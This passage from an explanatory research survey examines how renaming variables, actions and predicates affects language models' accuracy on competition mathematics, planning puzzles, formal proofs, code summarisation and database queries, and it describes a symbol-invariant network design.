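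Meaningless file paths had much less effect on gpt-6.1-sol, another recent model. Chen, Lao and colleagues replaced the paths in 193 SWE-bench issues and let several systems search the repository and open complete files. Agentless chooses files by path before it reads any code, and its success collapsed. An agent using the older GPT-4.1-mini also became much worse at finding the faulty file, but one using gpt-6.1-sol did about as well as before. The experiment left the names inside the files unchanged, so the stronger model could still search for the functions and classes that the issue mentioned.

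## Does renaming expose the same weakness in mathematics, logic and planning?

A mathematics problem or logic puzzle usually fits on one page, so the solver doesn't have to search for information as it would in a software repository. Names should therefore matter less, provided that the question states everything the solver needs. In practice, the effect of renaming depends heavily on which words the tester replaces.

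### What counts as a name

| Field | Original | Renamed | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | If 3x + 2 = 14, what is x? | If 3k + 2 = 14, what is k? | Numbers, operations and constants such as π |
| Word problem | Mia has 5 pens and gives Omar 2. How many does Mia have left? | Lena has 5 pens and gives Ravi 2. How many does Lena have left? | The numbers, and who gives what to whom |
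| Logic | Every cat is a mammal. Tom is a cat. Is Tom a mammal? | Every lamp is a river. Tom is a lamp. Is Tom a river? | Words such as "every", and the links between the statements |
| Planning | Blocks A and B are on the table. Put A on B. | Objects A and B are planets. Make A crave B. | The conditions and effects of each action |

Renaming doesn't change the answers to the first three questions, which are 4, 3 and yes. The answer to the planning puzzle is a list of actions, so its words have to change along with those in the question. In the terms used for code, the first three answers should be invariant and the last should be equivariant.

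In the logic puzzle, "cat" and "mammal" are *predicates*, words that are true or false of a thing. Lamps aren't rivers, but the answer depends only on what follows from the stated facts, so it is the same under any names. The logic problems in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) use single letters, random strings of 20 letters, or words about films such as `is_animated` as predicates.

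Some words can't be replaced safely. "Jo worked for 2 weeks. How many days is that?" relies on a fact about weeks that isn't in the question, so replacing "weeks" with an invented word would make it unanswerable.

### Competition mathematics

The Putnam is a very hard annual contest for university students in North America. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) renamed the variables in all 1,051 distinct problems from 1938 to 2024, each in four ways. OpenAI's o3 model suggested the new names, and a program rejected any that clashed with a name already in the problem. The resulting benchmark, PutnamGAP, also contains rewrites that change more than names.

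One problem is about a buoy with volume V = (5/3)πr²h. The table shows the new names used in this problem and the average drop across all problems and all 18 models, calculated from the published scores.

| New names | V, r and h become | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | `volume`, `radius`, `altitude` | 0.8 |
| Unrelated words | `calendar`, `monument`, `daybreak` | 2.7 |
| Misleading | `surfacearea`, `perimeterlength`, `depthvalue` | 2.9 |
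| Random | `mnbvcxza`, `qzxwvtnp`, `yrklsfhd` | 3.2 |

In the mathematics problems, misleading names did hardly more harm than unrelated words, but in the code-matching and code-search tests they did far more harm than neutral names. One likely reason is that mathematics problems define each symbol, so the solver doesn't have to guess its meaning from the name. The original names are also mostly single letters that describe very little, so replacing them removes less information than replacing a function's name.

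The drops vary by model. This table gives the accuracy of six of the 18.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 38.5% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 21.4% |
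| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

With misleading names, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 5.6 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.8. But GPT-4o had few correct answers to begin with, so its relative drop was larger, at 28% compared with 7% for Gemini.

Many more individual results changed than these averages show. The models solved about 28% of the original problems on average. With descriptive names, they missed 30% of the problems they had solved before, or about 8.5% of all the problems, but they solved almost as many that they had previously missed. Hao and colleagues ran each model once per problem, so most of these changes are probably ordinary variation between attempts. With misleading names, the share of previously solved problems that the models missed was 36%, so these names added only a little to this variation.

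The researchers also retested four of the models on problems they had solved originally but failed after renaming, this time giving them the opening of a correct solution. An expert's opening helped significantly more than asking again. The model's own earlier opening, rewritten with the new names, had no clear effect. If the models' only trouble had been connecting the new names to the right quantities, their own openings should have helped too. This is a weak test, though, because each opening stopped at the first equation.

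DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, lost more accuracy than average on a sample of 100 problems. Its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with random names and from 58.6% to 50.6% with misleading ones. Only the fall with random names was significant on its own (p = 0.021), and it would not remain significant after a correction for testing four kinds of names. The sample is too small to show that newer models are more sensitive to renaming, but the results give no sign that the problem has been solved.

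PutnamGAP's other rewrites keep the method of proof but change the setting and the answer. They lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 14.9 points, but they are new problems, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of renaming.

### Names and numbers in word problems

Changes to numbers also explain much of an earlier result on school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and filled each in 50 times with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

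In a separate comparison, accuracy stayed much closer to the original when only the names of people, foods and similar items changed than when only the numbers changed. New numbers change the answer and can make the arithmetic harder, so a drop in accuracy on those versions isn't evidence that a model depends on names.

The overall drop is also less certain than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers on average than the originals, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8. For 5 of the 8, the change was not significant under any of four other prompts, two of which asked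 the model to write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Planning with disguised actions

In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form the required stacks. To pick up a block from the table, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but replaces the words for the actions and conditions with unrelated ones. The table shows how to put block A on block B, using the wording from *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests.

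| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | A and B are clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, province B, planet A, harmony |
| First action | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Result | The hand is holding A | Pain A |
| Second action | Stack A on B | Overcome, with A and B |
| Result | A is on B | A craves B |

The prompt states the conditions and effects of every action, so the solver needs no other knowledge. But in the original version, a model can also use what it knows about real blocks, such as that you can't pick up the bottom block of a stack. The disguised version forces it to rely on the stated rules.

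GPT-4 solved far fewer planning puzzles when the names in them were changed. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave it 600 block-stacking puzzles with three to five blocks. It solved 34.3% in the ordinary wording, 4.3% when the names were replaced with misleading words, and 2.0% when they were replaced with random ones.

Models trained to reason at length did better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% when misleading words replaced the usual names. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings, but that version also gave the rules in a formal planning language instead of English, so the names may not explain all of the further drop. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every puzzle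 under every set of names in about a quarter of a second.

In the same paper, the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the mystery words back into ordinary ones, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. Not knowing what the words stood for was therefore only a small part of its difficulty.

The most recent results come from much harder puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They replaced the names of all actions, conditions and objects with random strings and used a separate program to check every plan.

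| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Even without meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best conventional planner, which solved 234 tasks with either set of names. But models that plan better aren't always less sensitive to names. GPT-5 solved more of the original tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the number it solved fell by more than twice as large a percentage after renaming. On the 45 Blocksworld tasks, GPT-5 went from 21 solved to 12, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 35 to 39.

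Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it repeatedly identified four of the eight renamed domains, including Blocksworld, from the rules alone, so it could have used what it had learned about them in training. But after renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it never identified. If recognition explained its strong result, it should have done much worse on the second group.

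*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far bigger difference between two recent models. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of Mystery Blocksworld puzzles on its own, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0%. The paper gives no matching scores for ordinary Blocksworld, but it includes a delivery puzzle in ordinary and disguised wording. GPT-5.4 solved 49.3% of the ordinary version and 7.3% of the disguised one, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of both.

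These drops are only rough estimates of the effect of renaming, because the two sets may not contain matching puzzles. A language model also graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan, so it may have rejected some valid alternatives. The amount of reasoning each model wrote could explain part of the gap between the models, as it may have for GPT-5.2 when predicting program outputs. When GPT-5.4 only had to translate the puzzle into a formal description for a conventional planner to solve, it reached 100% on both disguised sets.

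### Logic and formal proof

In formal proof, names can carry much more information than the letters in an equation. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step, and its theorems usually have descriptive names. For example, `add_comm` is the theorem that a + b = b + a. A model that recognises the name may be able to use the theorem without reading its statement.

*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) removed these clues from the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 theorems that builds up arithmetic from a few basic rules. The test renames all definitions, rules, theorems and operators, including the symbol for addition. Each prompt lists the renamed rules and the theorems proved so far, and the model must prove the next one using only basic steps.

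Renaming has six levels, from λ = 0 (original names) to λ = 1 (completely random names). Each character has a λ^2.5 chance of being replaced. At λ = 0.4 this is only about 10%, so most names are still recognisable. Five models attempted every theorem five times at each level.

Renaming significantly lowered accuracy for GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001). It did not significantly change accuracy for three models that reason at length: GPT-5 (p = 0.086), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31). All five models took significantly longer to answer after renaming.

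The tests don't establish Li's conclusion that the reasoning models kept the same accuracy. A real but modest drop could easily miss the significance threshold, and GPT-5's result came fairly close to it. Without the size of each drop, the result is hard to compare with those from planning or code. Partly changed names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones, and Li suggests that the remaining fragments are distracting.

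A prover that works in formal steps might depend less on names. Lean turns a theorem into a *proof state*, which lists the known facts and what remains to be proved. A step-by-step prover reads this state and proposes one step, Lean applies it, and the prover reads the new state. A whole-proof model instead reads the original theorem and writes the entire proof at once.

In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) show that the step-by-step design does provide a guarantee. Write s(T) for the chance that a prover succeeds on theorem T. If Lean turns T and T′ into the same proof state, a step-by-step prover starts from the same input both times, so

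s(T) = s(T′).

Under a broader guarantee, if one or more proof steps can turn two theorems into each other, the prover should finish both proofs in the same way. This holds when the prover takes one step after another, but fails when it explores many possible proofs with a limited budget, because the search may never return to a useful state.

Neither guarantee fully covers renaming. The theorem's name does not appear in the proof state, so changing it does not affect a step-by-step prover. But the state lists variables and known facts by name, so renaming them changes the input to a language model that reads the state as text.

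The same paper reports tests of whole-proof models on equivalent versions of 488 problems. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate fell from 78.4% to 71.1% on one half of the collection and from 61.7% to 59.7% on the other. Most of the rewrites rearranged the mathematics, for example by turning n + 1 into 1 + n, and only about a fifth also went through a variable-renaming step, so the drop can't be attributed to names. The experiments also don't compare whole-proof models with step-by-step ones.

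The evidence from other logic problems has the same limitation. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests models on formulas built from two-part conditions, such as "a or not b". It reports sharp changes in performance after several kinds of rewrite, including renamed variables, reordered conditions and added filler. Işık and Li avoid the renaming problem by building a network whose design makes it ignore which symbol is which.

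### How the fields compare with code

The table shows the model with the highest original score in each of four renaming tests from 2025 and 2026. Two of these are code tests from earlier sections.

| Task | New names | Model | Original | Renamed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | Random | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 7% |
| Planning tasks | Random | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% | 6% |
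| Predicting program outputs | Familiar but irrelevant | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 1% |
| Fixing bugs in repositories | Consistent new words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 8% |

These drops are fairly similar, but other models did much worse on the same tests. None of the results cover the strongest models of late 2026. The clearest improvement is in planning, where GPT-4.1 lost all of its solved tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about one in 17. In competition mathematics, strong models lose a smaller share than weak ones, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is a reason not to assume the drop will keep shrinking. There are no comparable percentages for formal proof.

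The tests rename different things, which could explain why older models failed so badly at planning but not at mathematics. PutnamGAP renames quantities but keeps mathematical vocabulary, such as plus signs and the word "volume". Mystery Blocksworld renames actions, which is more like renaming the plus sign and defining it in the prompt. Most code tests fall in between, because they rename a program's own functions but keep the language's keywords and operators.

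Even when models stay accurate after renaming, they often need more work to reach an answer. Renaming roughly doubled the number of actions DeepSeek-V4-Flash took in software repositories, and all five models in the Lean test took longer to respond. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated many more reasoning tokens for tasks with random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so some of its remaining failures may come from running out of tokens rather than being unable to follow the renamed rules.

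## What useful information is lost when names are removed?

One way to keep names from misleading a model is to delete them before it reads the code. A small calculation shows what is lost by doing this and when it is worthwhile.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a function sorts a list or searches it, and both kinds are equally common. The code's structure points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the names do so 95% of the time. Whichever answer is right, an error in one clue doesn't make an error in the other more likely. In 100 functions, the two clues combine like this.

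| | Structure right | Structure wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names right | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Names wrong | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The names and the structure conflict in 23 functions, and the names are right in 19 of those. The best rule is therefore to follow the names in every conflict. That gives 95% accuracy, the same as ignoring the structure.

The model can still use structure to judge how confident to be. The answer suggested by the names is right about 99% of the time when the structure agrees, but only 83% of the time when it conflicts. Using both clues lowers the average surprise at the right answer from 0.29 bits with names alone to 0.23 bits. The model therefore has a small incentive to learn the structure if training rewards accurate probabilities, but not if it rewards only correct answers.

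Deleting the names lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, a cost of 15 points on ordinary code. Now suppose the names are no better than coin flips in a share q of programs, and the model follows them anyway. Keeping and deleting the names give equal accuracy when

0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.8,

so q = 1/3. If the names in those programs are wrong 95% of the time, the equation becomes

0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.8,

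and q = 1/6. Even with names this misleading, deletion helps only if they appear in more than one program in six.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious, structure is equally reliable in both kinds of program, and the model can't distinguish good names from bad ones. It also assumes that the model doesn't adapt. With enough training on the mixed code, a model could learn how reliable the names had become, and the best rule that uses names is never worse than the best rule that ignores them.

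Another assumption is that the model scores 80% without names. Budiman and Minku's design-pattern detectors, which were trained on original code, lost about half their score when the names changed. But if a model read structure better, deleting names would lose less accuracy. If structure were right 90% of the time, the break-even share for coin-flip names would fall from one third to one ninth.

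Removing a feature can lower accuracy even when that feature doesn't predict the answer. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear models with more parameters than the data can determine. Accuracy can drop even if every answer appears equally often with every value of the feature. Removal can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. For example, a code model given no names might rely more on comments.

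### Summaries lose the subject of the code

Le and colleagues measured how much renaming worsens code summaries, using the same four models as in their output-prediction tests. The models summarised Python classes from ClassEval, the individual methods in those classes, and competition solutions from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded the summaries, and the researchers converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Each cell gives the score with the original names, then the score after renaming.

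| What the model summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Methods in classes | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Competition code | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Scores fell by an average of 19 points for whole classes but by only about 3 for competition code. (The paper's text gives Llama 4's last score as 80.2, which would make the average drop slightly smaller.)

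Names in ClassEval are more descriptive than those in LiveCodeBench. Its variable names are typically about eight characters long, compared with two in LiveCodeBench. One ClassEval class is called `MinesweeperGame` and has methods such as `sweep` and `check_won`. With these names, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. After renaming, it described changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper.

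One of the competition functions turns a string into a palindrome by comparing letters at opposite ends and replacing both with whichever comes first in the alphabet. Renaming its variables made no real difference to the summary, because the function's whole purpose is clear from its operations and it has no wider subject to describe.

Lost information explains only part of GPT-4o's drop. DeepSeek V3 scored 76.7 on the same renamed classes, 18 points more than GPT-4o, so the code still contained enough information for a much better summary. A person who knew Minesweeper might recognise it from the code that increases the counts in neighbouring squares.

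A function's name matters more to a summary than the names of its parameters or local variables. Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time and scored the summaries by word overlap. The average ROUGE-L score was 16.8 after replacing the function's name, 18.5 after a parameter's and 19.0 after a local variable's. The function's name appeared only 1.1 times per snippet on average, less often than the other two kinds, so repetition doesn't explain its importance.

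### What training on neutral names costs

A model may also do badly without names because it was never trained without them. To test this, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to summarize code with original names, neutral names or an equal mixture of the two. These are the ROUGE-L scores for CodeT5.

| CodeT5 trained on | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
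| Original names | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Neutral names | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| Half and half | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |

Training on neutral names lowered CodeT5's score on ordinary code by 1.8 points and raised its score on misleading names by 3.3. Training on the mixture didn't lower its score on ordinary code and helped as much on neutral names as training on neutral names alone, but it raised the score on misleading names by only 0.7 points. CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B showed much the same pattern, although the mixture slightly lowered their scores on ordinary code.

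A likely reason for the mixture's weakness is that placeholders are easy to recognise. A model can learn to rely on the operations when variables have names like `var0`, but still rely on the names when they are real words. Misleading names are real words, so nothing in the mixture teaches the model not to rely on them.

The table also roughly shows how much of the loss training can repair. The CodeT5 model trained on original names scored 5.9 points lower when tested on neutral names. Training on neutral names recovered 2.5 of those points. The other 3.4 were probably lost mostly because the code no longer contains words that a summary needs. For the other two models, training recovered 36% and 49% of the loss.

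By the same break-even calculation, training CodeT5 on neutral names would help more than it hurts only if more than 35% of the functions had misleading names, since 1.79/(1.79 + 3.26) ≈ 0.35. The threshold is 20% for CodeBERT and 29% for DeepSeek-Coder. Shen and colleagues warn that their tests don't show how common such names are, but it would be surprising if even a fifth of the functions in an ordinary project had names borrowed from unrelated functions.

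### When a name links a question to the data

Names can matter even more in databases, where a column's contents may not reveal what they mean. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) gives an example from systems that turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The `label` column of a table called `molecule` contained plus and minus signs, and no analysis of the table's structure could have shown which sign meant "carcinogenic". Asked about carcinogenic compounds, the system wrote a faulty query that used the minus sign. When the column was named `carcinogenic_flag`, the system correctly used the plus sign.

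Descriptive names also let a system guess information it hasn't been given. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that receives a list of business terms but not the database's table and column names. It normally learns those names from a tool that translates the terms into SQL. Without the tool, it has to guess them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 76.8% of tasks without the tool when the databases had their original names. Column names were often easy to guess. For example, the column for an album's ID was called `AlbumId`. When the researchers replaced the names with codes such as `c_06e4c`, success fell to 22.2%. This drop is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because no model could infer `c_06e4c` from the word "album".

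A simple lookup restored the missing link by showing which column each term referred to. It scored higher than the translation tool in all eight of the study's settings, and the difference was significant in six. By contrast, a dictionary had barely helped GPT-4 with Mystery Blocksworld.

### Do names help a program find proofs?

A theorem's truth doesn't depend on what anyone calls its parts, but names can still help a prover decide what to try next. Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues (2022), in *Passport*, tested this in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They started with three tools that predict the next step of a proof. These tools could see the shape of each formula and the category of each name, but not the name itself. Passport gave them three more kinds of information:

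- a separate tag for each common name
- the pieces of each name, so that `posnatMult` becomes `posnat` and `Mult`
- the file and module in which the named item is defined.

Parts of a name can connect related proofs. Coq's library uses `Rplus` for adding real numbers and `plus` for adding natural numbers, and the same two steps prove a similar fact about each. A tool that detects the shared word "plus" can reuse those steps. The module where something is defined can also help. For example, "and", "not" and "if and only if" all come from a module called `Logic`, and one Coq command handles all three well.

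The researchers tested the tools on 10,782 theorems from 26 projects kept out of training. With names added, the three tools proved 14%, 29% and 33% more theorems. Together, the original tools proved 1,259 theorems, and the three tools with names proved 38% more. The paper's larger figure of 45% counts every theorem proved by either set of tools, so it compares six tools with three. Part of that gain may come from having more attempts, since pooling many training runs of the same kind of model can raise the total by 22%.

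As with summaries, the names of local variables mattered least. Adding only these names increased the number of proofs by 0.5%, compared with 8% for type constructors (which build values of a given type) and 16% for global definitions such as functions and theorems.

However, these gains overstate the value of the *words* in names. The original tools couldn't tell one function from another, such as addition from multiplication, but a consistent renaming would have kept them distinct. The pieces of names are the closest measure of descriptive content, and adding them to the full set of names increased the number of proofs by only 7%. In a separate comparison, adding locations increased it by 12.6%.

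*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) uses graph structure instead of words to supply the distinctions that names would provide. The model represents Coq's library as a graph in which every use of a function links to its definition and every local variable links to the place that binds it. For each new definition, it computes a list of numbers to represent the definition from that definition's own graph.

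In tests on software packages it had not seen in training, Graph2Tac proved 26.1% of theorems when it read new definitions without their names. A version that also read the names proved 24.1%, and one that couldn't read new definitions proved 17.4%. Names therefore gave the model no clear advantage once it could read the definitions. The researchers wonder whether names made part of the training too easy, but the small gap isn't good evidence that names do harm, because the version with names did slightly better on one package (268 of 309 theorems, against 267).

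Names also helped the model tell similar things apart. Coq defines `true` and `false` as two values with nothing inside them, so without names their graphs are identical and the model represents them by the same numbers. The operations "and" and "or" then become indistinguishable too, because swapping `true` and `false` turns one into the other. Graph2Tac usually avoids this by storing separate numbers for definitions it learned in training. When the researchers made it recalculate all these numbers from the graphs, the version with names did as well as before, but the nameless version did worse, possibly because it could no longer tell such definitions apart.

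*ENIGMA Anonymous* (2020) describes software that guides an automatic theorem prover without using any symbol names, so that what it learns doesn't depend on one project's terminology. One version keeps only each symbol's kind and number of inputs. Addition becomes `f2`, as does every other function with two inputs. Even so, the survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) reports that this method "performed surprisingly well in practice".

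None of the models in Li's renamed Lean game, which also supplied every definition, explicitly translated the strange names back into ordinary arithmetic.

### What the code does and what its author meant

Names are hardest to replace as evidence of what the author intended. Suppose `average_price` mistakenly divided the total by `len(prices) + 1`. Once the function is renamed, a model could trace every step correctly and still not know that anything was wrong, because the remaining code shows only what the function does, while the original name indicated that it should compute an average.

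Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models a program and an *assertion*, the line of a test that specifies the expected result, and asked whether the assertion was correct. One of the tests was called `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, from which a reader can infer that the program should report an error if the path already exists. The researchers replaced test names like this with `test0` and so on, and variable names with `var0`, `var1` and so on.

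Accuracy fell for every model with each of three prompts, by between 2.4 and 15.4 points. When the prompt included the whole class, GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.5% to 47.1%, and Codestral, a model specialised for code, fell from 88.6% to 84.9%. Some of the drop may reflect a stronger tendency to answer "no". The three general-purpose models already tended to reject assertions, and several of their scores were below the 50% expected from guessing.

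Ignoring names would not make a model reliable on this task. In another experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues showed models correct assertions from automatically generated tests, which have generic names, next to either working or buggy code. With the whole class in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.3% of the correct assertions next to working code but only 46.6% next to buggy code. It sometimes treated the bug as the intended behaviour. A model that judged assertions only by what the code did would make this mistake whenever the bug affected the result.

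The value of a name therefore depends on how much of the answer is already in the code.

| Task | What the code can settle | What a good name can add |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | The whole answer, given the input | Nothing, except a shortcut for a model that traces badly |
| Prove a theorem | Whether a proof works | A hint about which step to try |
| Summarise or search for code | What operations it performs | Its subject, such as prices or Minesweeper |
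| Query a database | How the tables are organised | What a column means |
| Judge a test or find a bug | What the program does | What the author intended |

When the task is to predict a program's output, or to find a variable's type that the nearby code determines, names can only mislead a model that can trace code perfectly. In the other tasks, a wrong name can also mislead the model, but deleting all the names removes evidence that it may have no other way to get.

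The damage from a wrong name also depends on whether anything checks the answer. In Coq, a misleading theorem name can waste a prover's time but can't get a false proof accepted, because Coq checks every step. A database has no such check, so if someone had given the name `carcinogenic_flag` to the wrong column, the query would still run and return a believable number.

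## Can a model be made to ignore misleading names and still use good ones?

A model that gives the same answer under every renaming can't ignore misleading names and still use good ones. Suppose one copy of `average_price` keeps its names and another takes its names from a function that counts vowels. The two copies are alpha-equivalent, so the model has to describe them in the same way. If it says that the first copy averages prices, it has to say the same of the second, even though none of its names refer to prices.

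Exact invariance is therefore the right aim only when names carry no information about the answer. For other tasks, researchers have tried methods that reduce the influence of names without removing it.

### Networks that can't tell one name from another

A Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, normally learns a separate list of numbers, or *embedding*, for each token. The letters a and b therefore have different embeddings, and nothing forces the network to treat them alike. Işık and Li designed a version with only two embeddings for all interchangeable symbols, one meaning "this symbol" and the other "some other symbol".

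The network makes one copy of the input, called a *stream*, for each symbol. In the stream for `a`, every `a` gets the first embedding (★ below) and every other symbol gets the second (○). Fixed words such as "and" keep their own embeddings.

| Stream | "a and not b" | Letters swapped: "b and not a" |
|---|---|---|
| For a | ★ and not ○ | ○ and not ★ |
| For b | ○ and not ★ | ★ and not ○ |

Swapping the letters only swaps the two rows. All streams pass through the same weights, so the network does the same calculations as before, with the labels exchanged.

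One stream alone loses too much information. In "a and (b or not c)", the stream for a represents b and c identically, so the formula looks the same as "a and (b or not b)", in which the bracket is always true. The network therefore also builds a combined view by averaging the streams at every position, then replacing the average wherever a symbol appears with the numbers from that symbol's own stream. Each stream can use this view. When Işık and Li removed it, accuracy on their larger propositional logic test fell from 95.1% to 72.4%.

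To choose the next output token, the network scores each fixed token by averaging over all streams and scores each symbol using that symbol's own stream.

Let r be a renaming that turns symbol i into r(i). The proof of invariance shows that, after every layer, the stream for r(i) in the renamed input holds the same numbers as the stream for i in the original.

1. This is true at the start, because a stream records where its symbol appears and not which letter it is.
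2. Calculations within a stream preserve it, because all streams share the same weights.
3. The combined view preserves it, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the streams, and each symbol's positions receive numbers from the matching stream.
4. The score for r(i) is therefore the same as the score for i was before, so the network writes the renamed version of its original answer.

In the notation used earlier, f(r(x)) = r(f(x)) for every r. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, and an untrained network of this design would satisfy it too.

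### How well the invariant network works

Işık and Li tested the network on two kinds of logic problem. In the first, it had to find truth values that satisfy a formula of propositional logic. In the second, it had to write a sequence of events that satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic, which can state, for example, that p holds at every moment or at some moment.

They also added a name shortcut to the training data by renaming the symbols in each example so that the names always first appeared in the same order in the answer. The test problems didn't follow this pattern.

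| Network | Training data | Propositional logic | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Ordinary | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| Conventional | Fixed order | 41.6% | 34.1% |
| Conventional, with random renaming during training | Fixed order | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| Random-vector embeddings | Fixed order | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| Symbol-invariant | Fixed order | 98.0% | 98.2% |

The shortcut ruined the conventional network's performance but could not affect the invariant network, which did at least as well as a conventional network trained on ordinary data. Randomly renaming variables during training also recovered nearly all of the lost performance. On temporal logic, guaranteed invariance added only 0.3 points of accuracy.

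The invariant network's advantage was clearer with less data. When Işık and Li cut the training set from 800,000 examples to 80,000, the invariant network solved 70.4% of the propositional problems and the conventional one 63.3%. Random renaming made the conventional network more consistent but less accurate, at 57.5%. A conventional network may need many examples to learn that names don't matter, and this one apparently had too few to also learn the logic.

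They measured consistency by giving a network many renamed versions of one problem, translating the answers back to the original names, and counting how many different answers remained. With P versions and U different answers, the score is

1 − (U − 1)/(P − 1),

which is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. The invariant network scored exactly 1, as the theorem requires. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the propositional problems but scored only 0.01 on those with five symbols. With 120 versions of each problem, that means about 119 different answers. Nearly all of them were correct, because most formulas have many solutions. Some of the variation may also have nothing to do with names, since GPT-5.2 can answer the same question differently on two attempts.

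The design also lets a network handle more symbols than it saw in training, because a new symbol only needs a new stream. A network trained on at most five symbols solved 95.1% of propositional problems and 90.5% of temporal ones in a test with up to ten symbols.

But attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, takes more computation with every stream, growing as S × L² instead of L² for an input of L tokens and S symbols. Ten symbols were manageable, with the average time per propositional formula rising only from 3.4 to 5.1 milliseconds. Işık and Li expect the computation to be prohibitive for programs with hundreds of local variables. The network also can't output a new name, since every symbol it writes needs a stream from the input, so it couldn't write a function that introduces a new variable, at least without a reserve of spare streams.

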